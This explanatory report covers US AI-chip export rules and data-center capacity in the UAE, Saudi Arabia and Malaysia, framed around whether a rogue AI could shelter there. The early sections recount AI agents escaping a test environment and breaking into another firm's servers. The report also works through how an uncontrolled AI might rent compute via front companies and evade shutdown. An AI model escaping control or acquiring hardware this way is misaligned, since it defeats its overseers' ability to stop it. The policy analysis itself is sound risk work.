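# Gulf and Southeast Asian computing hubs under United States chip controls, and whether a rogue AI could find refuge there

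## What a refuge would need, and how chip export control works

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are building large data centers that run on American artificial intelligence (AI) chips, mostly Nvidia's. Each is becoming a computing hub, a country that builds most of its data-center capacity for customers abroad. The United States restricts who may buy advanced AI chips and, since November 2026, who may rent large amounts of their computing power. It applies these restrictions to companies outside its borders as well. American officials wrote the rules mainly with China in mind, along with Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under US arms embargoes.

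A newer worry is that the same data centers could host a rogue AI, an AI system that runs outside the control of its developer or any authorized operator, whether as one copy or many. The idea drew wide attention in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. Experts disagree about what the incident amounted to. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed lax security and said the agents had only done what their training rewarded. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, was more concerned that a system could next rent hardware from an outside cloud provider, where its developer could no longer turn it off.

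Such a system would still have to run somewhere. One possibility is a partly cooperative jurisdiction, a state that usually works with the United States on export control and crime but has its own interests, other partners and uneven enforcement. The three hubs fit that description and have plenty of chips. The other possibility is a pariah state such as North Korea or Iran, which is heavily sanctioned, has few chips, and would probably refuse a foreign request to shut anything down. In which kind of state would a rogue AI last longer?

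A refuge for a rogue AI would need enough machines capable of running it, and a government and hardware owners unwilling to cooperate with Washington. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described to Gulf News a scenario in which people shut a model down in one place only to find it "popping up over in Russia", beyond their reach. He called this completely unrealistic for now because so few facilities in the world can run the strongest models.

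### Hardware, access and time

A refuge is a place where a rogue AI could keep running on useful hardware long after people elsewhere wanted it stopped. It has to offer hardware good enough to run the model, a way to access that hardware, and time before someone with the authority and means cuts the system off. A place that fails badly on any one of these is not a refuge.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run it. The chips need enough combined memory to hold the weights, and they must calculate fast enough for the model to get anything done. A single copy of one of today's best models may fit on a few servers, so Thickstun's claim that these models need "massive data centers" just to run is probably too strong. But an ordinary office computer can't run one, and the machines that can are in relatively few places.

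A rogue AI would also need access to the chips. It could rent computing time, perhaps through a front company or a human helper, or it could break in. Someone who already controls the chips could also decide to run it. Renting is the natural route in a hub, where operators make their living by selling computing time over a network to customers they may never meet. A pariah state rents out little computing time, so an AI there would have to break in or find someone willing to run it.

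How much time a rogue AI has depends on whether anyone notices it and whether the people who could stop it are willing to. In Aguirre's example, it goes unnoticed because it pays its own bills or because the customer who pays doesn't know it is there. A pariah state's advantage is that it may be less willing to stop the AI, but this is easy to overrate. A government that would ignore a request from Washington might still object to an uncontrolled program occupying its scarce machines, and shut it down for its own reasons.

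Export controls matter here because they affect where advanced chips end up and what a data center must find out about its customers.

### Why American rules follow a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations govern the export, re-export and transfer of controlled goods. They cover many goods besides weapons, including machine tools, chemicals, encryption software, thermal cameras, AI chips and the servers that contain those chips.

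BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, distinguishes three kinds of movement. Shipping a server from California to Dubai is an export. Sending it on from Dubai to Oman is a reexport. Selling it to another firm in Dubai is a "transfer (in-country)", which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. A seller may need permission for any of the three.

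Goods of US origin stay subject to the EAR "wherever located". That rule alone would leave out many AI chips, because Nvidia has its advanced chips fabricated mainly in Taiwan. BIS covers these through a foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to advanced chips made abroad if the factory depends on certain American technology, software or equipment. In BIS's April 2026 text, this applied to chips bound for any country.

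BIS can investigate abroad and check on goods after delivery, but its own rules commit its officials to act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. It can fine a company or refuse it future chips, but it cannot itself shut down a data center in Malaysia. Much therefore depends on the local government, which is why "partly cooperative" is a useful category.

### What a license is

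A chip can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. Whether it needs one depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. BIS reviews an exporter's application under a policy it has announced in advance. That policy may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review, which starts from neither presumption.

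The license review policy can matter more than the license requirement. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license, but their odds of getting one had changed. License applications for the UAE now carry a presumption of approval, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

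The EAR also includes license exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying for a license if it meets the conditions and keeps the required records.

Both kinds of permission can impose duties on the buyer. For chips going to China, the law firm Pillsbury says the requirements cover the buyer's physical security and its procedures for preventing "unauthorized remote access by unauthorized parties". BIS had human customers in mind, but those words, read literally, would also cover a rogue AI.

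### Buying a chip and renting one

With remote access, a customer rents computing power, sends programs and data over a network to a chip that stays in the data center, and receives the results. Under the definitions above, nothing has obviously been exported to the customer, and for years BIS took that view. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR".

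Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them in third countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS changed course in November 2026 with a rule that requires a license for chips going to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other restricted states.

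For a rogue AI, renting computing power is more relevant than buying chips, because it would have nowhere to take delivery of servers and no particular need to own them. It would need an account, a means of payment and an operator who asks few questions. Until late 2026, American export law barely covered that kind of transaction.

### Country groups

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups and treats each group differently. Three of these groups, all listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*, matter for the hubs.

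Group D:4 lists countries that raise concern over missile technology, but BIS also uses it as one of the lists that trigger the license requirement for advanced chips. Group D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip restrictions reach further for D:5 than for the other groups, because they also apply to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country, wherever that company operates. BIS treats Macau the same way for this purpose. Group A:5 lists close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Australia, for which the widest license exceptions are available.

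In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), BIS moved the UAE from one end of this scheme to the other, taking it out of D:4 and D:3 (the group for chemical and biological weapons concerns) and putting it into A:5, effective July 10. BIS still requires a license for advanced chips going to the UAE unless the recipient is an approved entity, meaning a UAE government agency or a company that the EAR name as allowed to receive such chips there without a license. Other buyers in the UAE therefore cannot buy AI chips as freely as a buyer in Japan can.

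| Country | Country group | License for advanced AI chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | A:5 since July 2026, before that D:3 and D:4 | Needed, except for approved entities |
| Saudi Arabia | Two of the D groups | Needed |
| Malaysia | None of the D groups | Needed since November 2026, except for recipients with a US headquarters or parent that meet the reporting terms |
| China, Iran, North Korea | D:5 | Needed, also for their companies abroad |

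Saudi Arabia's position dates from October 2023, when BIS extended the chip restrictions to a number of Middle Eastern and other countries, but not to Malaysia. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors* (2023), BIS did this because it had seen Chinese entities use third countries to divert or access restricted goods.

### Measuring chips: total processing performance

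The rules need a number for how powerful a chip is, and BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of the matrix arithmetic inside an AI model, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Chipmakers usually advertise the doubled figure already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

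Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip first sold in 2022, has an advertised peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives 15,840; National Law Review uses the slightly more exact 15,832. The calculation must use the "dense" speed. Nvidia also quotes a speed twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros and the chip can skip them.

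Multiplying by bit length stops a seller from making a chip look weaker or stronger by changing the number format. The H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 1,980 × 8 gives the same 15,840. BIS rates a data center by adding up the TPP of its chips. The November 2026 threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s.

TPP measures peak arithmetic but not memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but well over one and a half times the memory, so fewer H200s can hold a given model. To know whether a rogue AI could run on a particular set of machines, one also needs their memory capacity, which the export threshold does not measure.

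### From megawatts to chips

Announcements about hubs usually give electric power instead of chip counts. Humain, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has published both for one project, which allows a rough conversion. The first stage of its plan with Nvidia allots 14 megawatts (MW) to about 6,000 B300 chips, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). That is about 2.3 kilowatts per chip, or about 430 chips per megawatt. This power has to run the rest of the server and the networking equipment as well as the chip, and usually cooling too.

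The next stage would use more power per chip. Humain plans 70 MW for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. The whole program involves about 27,000 chips, which leaves about 21,000 for this stage, at 3.3 kilowatts each. A megawatt therefore supports between 300 and 430 current chips, and a full one-gigawatt campus would hold between 300,000 and 430,000.

These ratios give little more than orders of magnitude. Companies do not always make clear whether a megawatt figure covers the whole site or only the computers, and they often announce power capacity long before they have any chips. A B300 has roughly 54,000 TPP, according to National Law Review, so Humain's 14 MW would amount to about 324 million TPP, equivalent to about 20,000 H100s. The 12 million TPP in the November rule would use about half a megawatt of that. A rogue AI that needed only a few servers would be hard to detect from a site's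 electricity use.

### Rules written for another target

BIS did not design these controls to catch a rogue AI. The stated purpose of the November 2026 rule, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power", meaning companies tied to China and the other restricted states. A data center must therefore check who its customers are and who owns or controls them, to establish whether any customer has an owner or parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

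A rogue AI has no headquarters. If it rented through a company in, say, Cyprus with a real director and no Chinese owner, the data center could carry out the required check honestly and find nothing wrong. If it rented enough computing power through a Chinese front company, the rule might catch it by accident. The new control also does not cover chips inside the United States because, as National Law Review points out, those have never been exported.

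Any conclusion about rogue AI drawn from these controls is therefore an inference. The inference is fairly safe for hardware, because a license requirement that keeps advanced chips out of Iran prevents any software, including a rogue AI, from running on them there. It is much weaker for access, where checking a customer's nationality helps only if the operator also discovers during the check that there is no real customer behind the account.

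## Data centers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia: what runs, what is licensed and what is only announced

A rogue AI could use only machines that are already running, but announcements of new data centers usually include much more. A single figure in megawatts may combine working machines, construction sites, chips that Washington has approved but nobody has delivered, and plans for the 2030s. The gap between announced and operating capacity is large in all three hubs. Malaysia has about five times as much capacity under construction or planned as it has in operation, and the campus planned in Abu Dhabi would have more than sixteen times the capacity that the UAE's main operator now runs there.

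Washington approves chip exports by number of chips, but builders report data center capacity in megawatts, so comparing the two requires a conversion. At the 300 to 430 chips per megawatt calculated above from Humain's figures, an approval for 35,000 chips covers about 80 to 120 MW.

### Stargate UAE and the Abu Dhabi campus

The Gulf's largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus, a plan for up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centers on about 26 square kilometers near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster of AI chips. People often confuse the two. The National's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026), published in January, refers to a "5-gigawatt Stargate UAE". The same newspaper's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an opinion article from late October, distinguishes the campus from its first phase and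 describes everything after that phase as existing only on paper.

The cost in that headline is almost certainly for the smaller project. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the price of the 1 GW cluster at $30 billion. Spread over 5 GW, that would be $6 billion per gigawatt, and a Saudi loan described below works out to nearly twice that for the chips alone.

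Construction of the cluster began in 2025, and G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company leading the project, promised the first 200 MW for 2026. In February the contractor ALEC reported that the structures were up and mechanical and electrical work was well under way (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In May the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country and the 200 MW would start "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August Greg Jasmin, chief commercial officer of the G42 group's data-center company, Khazna Data Centers, said builders had enclosed two 100 MW buildings within about a year of the project's announcement (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). He still expected to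 hand over capacity to customers before the end of 2026.

Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) expected 500 MW by the end of the year, which doesn't fit this sequence. The figure of 200 MW is probably right, because it matches the two 100 MW buildings and later reports returned to it.

Even the 200 MW may not be running yet. In late October, The National reported that it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed. On November 18, Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, wrote that Nvidia "will supply" the cluster's GB300 chips, although the ambassador had announced deliveries six months earlier. It is safest to count all of Stargate UAE as under construction.

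The UAE capacity that is certainly running is older and smaller. Khazna has about 300 MW working there and almost 370 MW more in construction or final testing. Jasmin expected nearly 700 MW to be live within 12 to 14 months, all of it already leased. A rough check supports the 300 MW figure. That capacity would use 2.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity at full load for a year, and all the UAE's data centers used about 3 TWh in 2025. Khazna therefore seems to have most of the country's capacity. Much of Khazna's capacity probably does ordinary work such as hosting company databases, since its 30 live centers average only about 10 MW each and Jasmin describes AI sites as "totally different" in size and complexity.

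With the other 4 GW built, the campus at full load would use a quarter as much electricity as the entire UAE did in 2025. A solar and battery project should deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and two state-backed companies are building a 1 GW gas plant for data centers. People who spoke to Reuters said Emirati officials began to consider spreading the later phases of the campus across the country after Iranian strikes hit data centers in March 2026. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

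Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. When the partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, they said G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips. Cisco, which makes network equipment, and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, are also partners. Microsoft, which is not a partner, invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能* (2026). It is also one of eight American companies that may bring advanced chips to their own UAE data centers without a license, EnterpriseAM reported in late October 2026.

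In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips, enough for roughly half of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. Since July 2026 G42 and its cloud company Core42 have been able to buy chips without individual licenses, but this permission expires on April 6, 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS decides otherwise.

### Humain's targets and its building sites

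Saudi Arabia has put most of its effort into one company, Humain, whose targets have grown much faster than its construction. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. In November Humain announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, some of them in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. By February 2026 it expected to need 400,000 over four years, Semafor reported. It now aims for about 3 GW of data centers by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) also reports a target of 1.7 GW in 2027.

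These targets are hard to reconcile. At current ratios of power to chips, 400,000 chips would use 0.9 to 1.3 GW, less than half of the 3 GW planned for 2030. Customers who bring their own chips could fill some of the rest. The 2027 target of 1.7 GW is harder to explain, because that much working capacity would hold at least half a million chips, and the United States approved 35,000 for Humain in November 2025. Humain may be counting grid connections and finished buildings, whether or not they contain machines.

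Humain's borrowing fits that reading. On November 8, 2026, it took two loans from Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, according to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a Nexithon Technologies blog post. One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips that will draw about 25 MW. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW, about 40 times as much.

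The clearest example of construction is at Oxagon, the industrial district of Neom, a development on the Red Sea coast. Work started there around early September 2026. The first phase should reach 360 MW, of which 100 MW is under construction. Customers should get the first capacity in stages from late 2027. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that 100 MW.

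Humain's October 2026 agreement with Nvidia, for up to 84 MW and about 27,000 chips, is more modest than the gigawatt targets and more specific. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» و«إنفيديا» توسعان تعاونهما في السعودية بقدرة 84 ميغاواط* sets out the phases:

- 14 MW of B300 systems for Humain Cloud, the company's own rental service, starting in the last quarter of 2026
- 50 MW of the newer Vera Rubin systems for one American customer, starting in June 2027
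- 20 MW of Vera Rubin systems for Humain Cloud, starting in July or August 2027

According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), Humain has not named the American customer. The customer's block would hold about 15,000 chips. The two Vera Rubin phases still depend on final agreements, so only the 14 MW had a start date in 2026.

The original 18,000 chips belong to a separate plan with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In November 2025 Humain and xAI said they would launch a first cluster with those chips and build a flagship data center of more than 500 MW, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025). A year later Hancock still described the flagship data center as a future project. If the 27,000 chips are in addition to the 18,000, the total is 45,000, more than the November 2025 approval covers. Humain would then need another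 license, or a partner with its own.

How much capacity runs in Saudi Arabia today is less clear. Some probably does, since Luma AI, a Californian video company in which Humain has invested, told Semafor in February 2026 that it would start using Saudi computing power within weeks. The property firm JLL counts about 1 GW running in the whole Middle East, with 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW in planning, according to EnterpriseAM. Subtracting Khazna's 300 MW in the UAE leaves a rough ceiling of about 700 MW for Saudi Arabia. The actual figure must be well below that, because several other countries in the region have data centers too.

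### Johor

Malaysia has the most capacity running of the three countries, mainly in Johor, the state across the water from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centers between 2019 and 2022 because it was short of land and power, and some of the demand moved to Johor. Johor's capacity grew from 10 MW in 2021 to 1,110 MW in 2026, according to a count by the property firm Knight Frank in The Straits Times' *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries*. BMI, a research firm in the Fitch group, counts only 925.6 MW for all of Malaysia, as Lianhe Zaobao's *AI需求强劲 柔佛成马国数据中心龙头* reported in October. The two firms must be measuring different things, since Johor can't have more capacity than the whole country. Malaysia probably runs around 1 GW, or somewhat more if Knight Frank's count is the better one.

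An older and much larger figure still circulates. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* interview in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding around 3 GW "over the last few years", as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Almost two years later, BMI counts about a third of that in operation and another 2.0 GW under construction, for a total of 2.9 GW. Patel's figure is therefore a good estimate of what Malaysia will have once builders finish the current sites, but it was far more than anyone could have used in early 2025.

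BMI lists another 3.1 GW as planned, and Johor's investment agency reports 65 projects in the state at various stages of approval. Malaysia's Data Centre Task Force, whose count is narrower, had approved 27 projects by July 2026, 16 of them in Johor. Only one of the 27 was operating, according to Lowyat.NET's *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026), so most of what runs in Johor today must have been approved earlier.

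Electricity is the main limit on growth. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that data centers could take about 40 percent of Johor's electricity by 2035, and about 31 percent of Malaysia's. The government already charges a new tariff to users that draw more than 100 MW and is considering a further "user-pays" scheme for large consumers. The head of the investment agency told The Straits Times that the power and water utilities had planned their upgrades for 2030 or 2035 and now have to make them immediately.

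Residents have joined the dispute because of water and noise. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reported that Malaysia's first protests against a data center were held in 2026 near Johor's southern tip. The residents complained of dust and feared for their water supply. In Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, neighbors' objections halted another project.

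Lenders still seem willing to finance data centers in Johor. In October 2026, seven banks lent DayOne, one of the state's largest operators, another 15 billion ringgit (about $3.7 billion), doubling its financing there (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

Each of the Gulf projects has a state-backed company at its center, while Johor has nothing comparable. DayOne, which is based in Singapore, began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS. BMI's list of leading operators also includes Bridge Data Centres from Singapore, AirTrunk from Australia and Yondr, which builds worldwide. Telekom Malaysia is building a 64 MW site with a unit of the Singaporean telecoms group Singtel. Patel said that Microsoft was building for itself, Oracle was building partly to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and ByteDance and other Chinese companies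 were also taking space directly. In the same interview, Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist, said that the Malaysian utility YTL Power hosts a large cluster of Nvidia chips on the same street as a data center run by GDS, which is next door.

Companies from different countries can work on the same data center. Keppel Data Centres of Singapore, a firm called DDSP and the Chinese construction company China Huashi together completed the Falcon Data Centre in Johor, which opened in October 2026, according to The Independent Singapore's *Lee Ting Han calls for stronger local supply chains*.

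Johor's neighbors are growing more slowly or started later. Singapore still has more capacity running than Johor in Knight Frank's ranking. But it has only 25 MW under construction and 207 MW planned, compared with 2,486 MW planned in Malaysia, according to Fitch Ratings figures in The Independent Singapore's *Singapore’s limited data centre capacity could drive more demand to Johor*. Its government recently awarded 200 MW of new capacity, far less than developers had asked for. Thailand is among the places operators consider when Johor's grid is full. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) reported a pipeline of 6 GW for all of Southeast Asia, and BMI's figures show 5.1 GW for Malaysia alone. The two counts may not match exactly, but they suggest that Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and the rest of the region have perhaps 1 GW in the pipeline between them.

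### The capacity figures side by side

The figures below for data centers running and under construction include ordinary ones as well as those built for AI, so they overstate the number of advanced chips.

| | Running | Under construction | Covered by US chip approvals | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About 300 MW, Khazna only (Aug. 2026, Khaleej Times) | Almost 370 MW at Khazna (Aug. 2026, Khaleej Times); Stargate UAE, 1 GW, first 200 MW due in 2026 (Sept. 2026, The Straits Times) | 35,000 chips for G42, or 80–120 MW (Nov. 2025, Hancock); license-free buying by G42 and Core42 from July 2026 to April 2027 (EnterpriseAM) | 5 GW campus, including Stargate UAE (Oct. 2026, The National) |
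| Saudi Arabia | No firm count; well under 700 MW (estimate from Aug. and Oct. 2026 figures, Khaleej Times and EnterpriseAM) | 100 MW at Oxagon (Oct. 2026, EnterpriseAM) | 35,000 chips for Humain, or 80–120 MW (Nov. 2025, Hancock) | About 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 (Oct. 2026, EnterpriseAM) |
| Malaysia | 926 MW (Oct. 2026, Lianhe Zaobao); 1,110 MW in Johor alone (Aug. 2026, The Straits Times) | 2.0 GW (Oct. 2026, Lianhe Zaobao) | No total, since most buyers needed no license before Nov. 2026 | A further 3.1 GW (Oct. 2026, Lianhe Zaobao) |

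Khazna's 370 MW may include the first buildings of Stargate UAE, so the two construction figures for the UAE should not be added together.

All three countries still have little data center capacity by world standards. Data centers worldwide used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate reported by UA.News. The UAE's 3 TWh was about 0.6 percent of that. The 1,110 MW that Knight Frank counts in Johor would use just under 10 TWh a year if it ran nonstop, or about 2 percent, and the rest of Malaysia would add something more. JLL's figure of 1 GW for the entire Middle East, including Saudi Arabia, also comes to a little under 2 percent at full load. The IEA estimates that the United States accounted for about 45 percent of the world total in 2024. If that share held in 2025, American data centers used around 70 times as much electricity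 as those in the UAE.

The plans would change this, though less than a reader of the headlines might expect. If by 2030 the UAE had finished its 5 GW campus, Humain had its 3 GW and Malaysia had built everything on BMI's list, the total would be about 14 GW. At full load, these data centers would use about 123 TWh a year, or about 13 percent of the 950 TWh that the IEA projects for data centers worldwide in 2030.

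Even a small share of the world's computing capacity can include a large number of chips. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE alone would house 60,000 to 86,000. All three countries therefore have, or will soon have, far more hardware than one copy of a leading model needs.

### Who controls the machines

Administrative control of a server means being able to decide which programs run on it, close a customer's account and erase the customer's data. The owner of the building often has none of these powers. It controls the electricity, cooling and doors, so it can switch off a row of servers, but it may not know whose program it is stopping. Jesse Marks, head of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. In practice, a company that rents out whole servers usually leaves the software to the customer and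 monitors little more than power use, faults and network traffic.

At Stargate UAE, different companies control the building and the computers. Khazna used to rely on vendors to run its data centers but now uses its own staff, which grew from 20 to more than 230 people in under a year. They monitor energy, cooling, equipment performance and security through one central system. Under the 2025 announcement, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the computers, so American administrators would be the first people able to find and stop a rogue program there. If G42 or Core42 buys chips for its own cloud service, an Emirati company would control the accounts, and the same group would also control the power if the chips are in a Khazna building. Amazon has both kinds of control at the data centers it owns and operates in the UAE.

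In Saudi Arabia, the division of control over buildings and machines differs at almost every site. DataVolt, a data-center developer, will own and operate the buildings at Oxagon, which it is developing with Humain. Arab News expects Nebius to install its own Nvidia-based machines there and rent them to customers around the world. A rogue AI that got into one of those customers' accounts would be running in DataVolt's building in Saudi Arabia, but Nebius would administer the machines. Humain has also agreed that Amazon will "deploy and manage" up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in a special zone in Riyadh. That would put 350 to 500 MW under American administration, several times the capacity of the Nvidia systems that Humain plans to install under the October 2026 agreement. Humain will presumably control the accounts on Humain Cloud. The unnamed American customer for the 50 MW block may run its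 dedicated machines itself or pay Humain to do so.

The Malaysian government is less directly involved in its country's data centers than either Gulf government is in its own. It approves the projects, and the national utility supplies the power, but private companies from several countries own the buildings and run the servers. Oracle keeps control of the underlying machines it rents to ByteDance, but a Chinese company that leases a hall and installs its own servers controls them itself, even if the landlord is Malaysian. To stop one program in Johor without cutting power to everything around it, the authorities would first have to find out which of these companies could log in to the server.

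## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It would have capped the number of advanced chips going to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and most other countries, and tied the number of chips a company could own to the security of its data centers. It also put the weights of the strongest closed AI models (those whose developers keep the weights private) under export control for the first time. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before that deadline, and BIS never enforced it.

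### Partner, capped and embargoed countries

The diffusion rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips from about 40 countries to the whole world, then relaxed it for some buyers based on where they were located and where their parent company had its headquarters. This divided countries into three groups, which *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an overview by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls Tiers 1, 2 and 3.

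Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in an online archive of AI laws, lists ten EU members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, and Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these countries could receive chips there without a license if they promised not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models. Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them and for their companies abroad.

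Every other country was in Tier 2 and had a cap. This group included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India, Israel, Switzerland and the 17 EU members that were not in Tier 1. The change was sharpest for countries like Malaysia, where most buyers had previously needed no license.

### The caps in H100s

The size of the cap depended on how the chips reached the country. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the limits convert as follows:

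| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Who shared the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, no license | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | One buyer, with its parent and sister companies |
| Individual licenses | 790 million for 2025–27 | 50,000 | The whole country |
| Individual licenses, after assurances from the government | Up to 1.58 billion for 2025–27 | 100,000 | The whole country |
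| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | One company in one country |
| Universal validated end user | 7 percent of the company's own computing power | Depends on the company | One company in one country |

A buyer using the low-volume exception only had to sign a statement about who it was and what it would do with the chips. The exception's text excludes only Macau, D:5 countries and their companies, but another clause of the rule seems to bar its use in Group D:4, which then included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The conflict was probably an oversight, because BIS's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), describes the exception as open to every country without an arms embargo.

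For larger purchases, BIS would have reviewed license applications with a presumption of approval until the country's allocation ran out, and refused them after that. Chips that arrived before 2025 would not have counted toward the allocation. A government could have raised its allocation, up to double, by giving Washington assurances.

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so that suppliers can ship to its data centers without a new license each time. The universal version was for companies based in Tier 1 countries, mainly the large American cloud providers. They could build almost anywhere but had to keep at least 75 percent of their computing power in Tier 1 countries and could place no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with the equivalent of one million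 H100s could therefore have placed up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia. The national version was mainly for companies based in Tier 2 countries. Each authorization covered one country and depended on an arrangement between that country's government and Washington.

### A data center in Johor and one in Abu Dhabi

Telekom Malaysia is building a 64 MW site with a Singtel unit. To fill a site that size with Nvidia B300s, a Malaysian company would have needed about 27,500 chips, at 430 per megawatt. At 54,000 TPP each, those chips would total 1.49 billion TPP, the equivalent of 94,000 H100s.

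The low-volume exception would have given the company about 500 B300s a year, or little more than 1 MW. Individual licenses could have covered 14,600, or 34 MW, if nobody else in Malaysia had used any of the allocation. A doubled allocation would have been just enough for the site, with almost nothing left for the rest of the country. As a national validated end user, the company could have filled the site by the end of 2025 and expanded to about 94,000 B300s, or 218 MW, in 2027. A Malaysian company with serious ambitions in AI would therefore have had to accept BIS's vetting and security conditions. A Singaporean operator in Johor would have faced the same limits, and a Chinese operator there could have expected a refusal.

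G42 would have had the same limits in Abu Dhabi. As a national validated end user, it could have owned about 79,000 B300s by the end of 2026, roughly enough for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. The full 1 GW cluster needs at least 300,000, more than three times the 2027 limit. An American partner with universal status could have owned the rest, but under the 7 percent limit it would have needed about 3 million B300s worldwide. The diffusion rule would probably have kept Stargate UAE from reaching its planned size unless BIS raised the limits or several American companies shared ownership.

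### Guards, logs and staff checks

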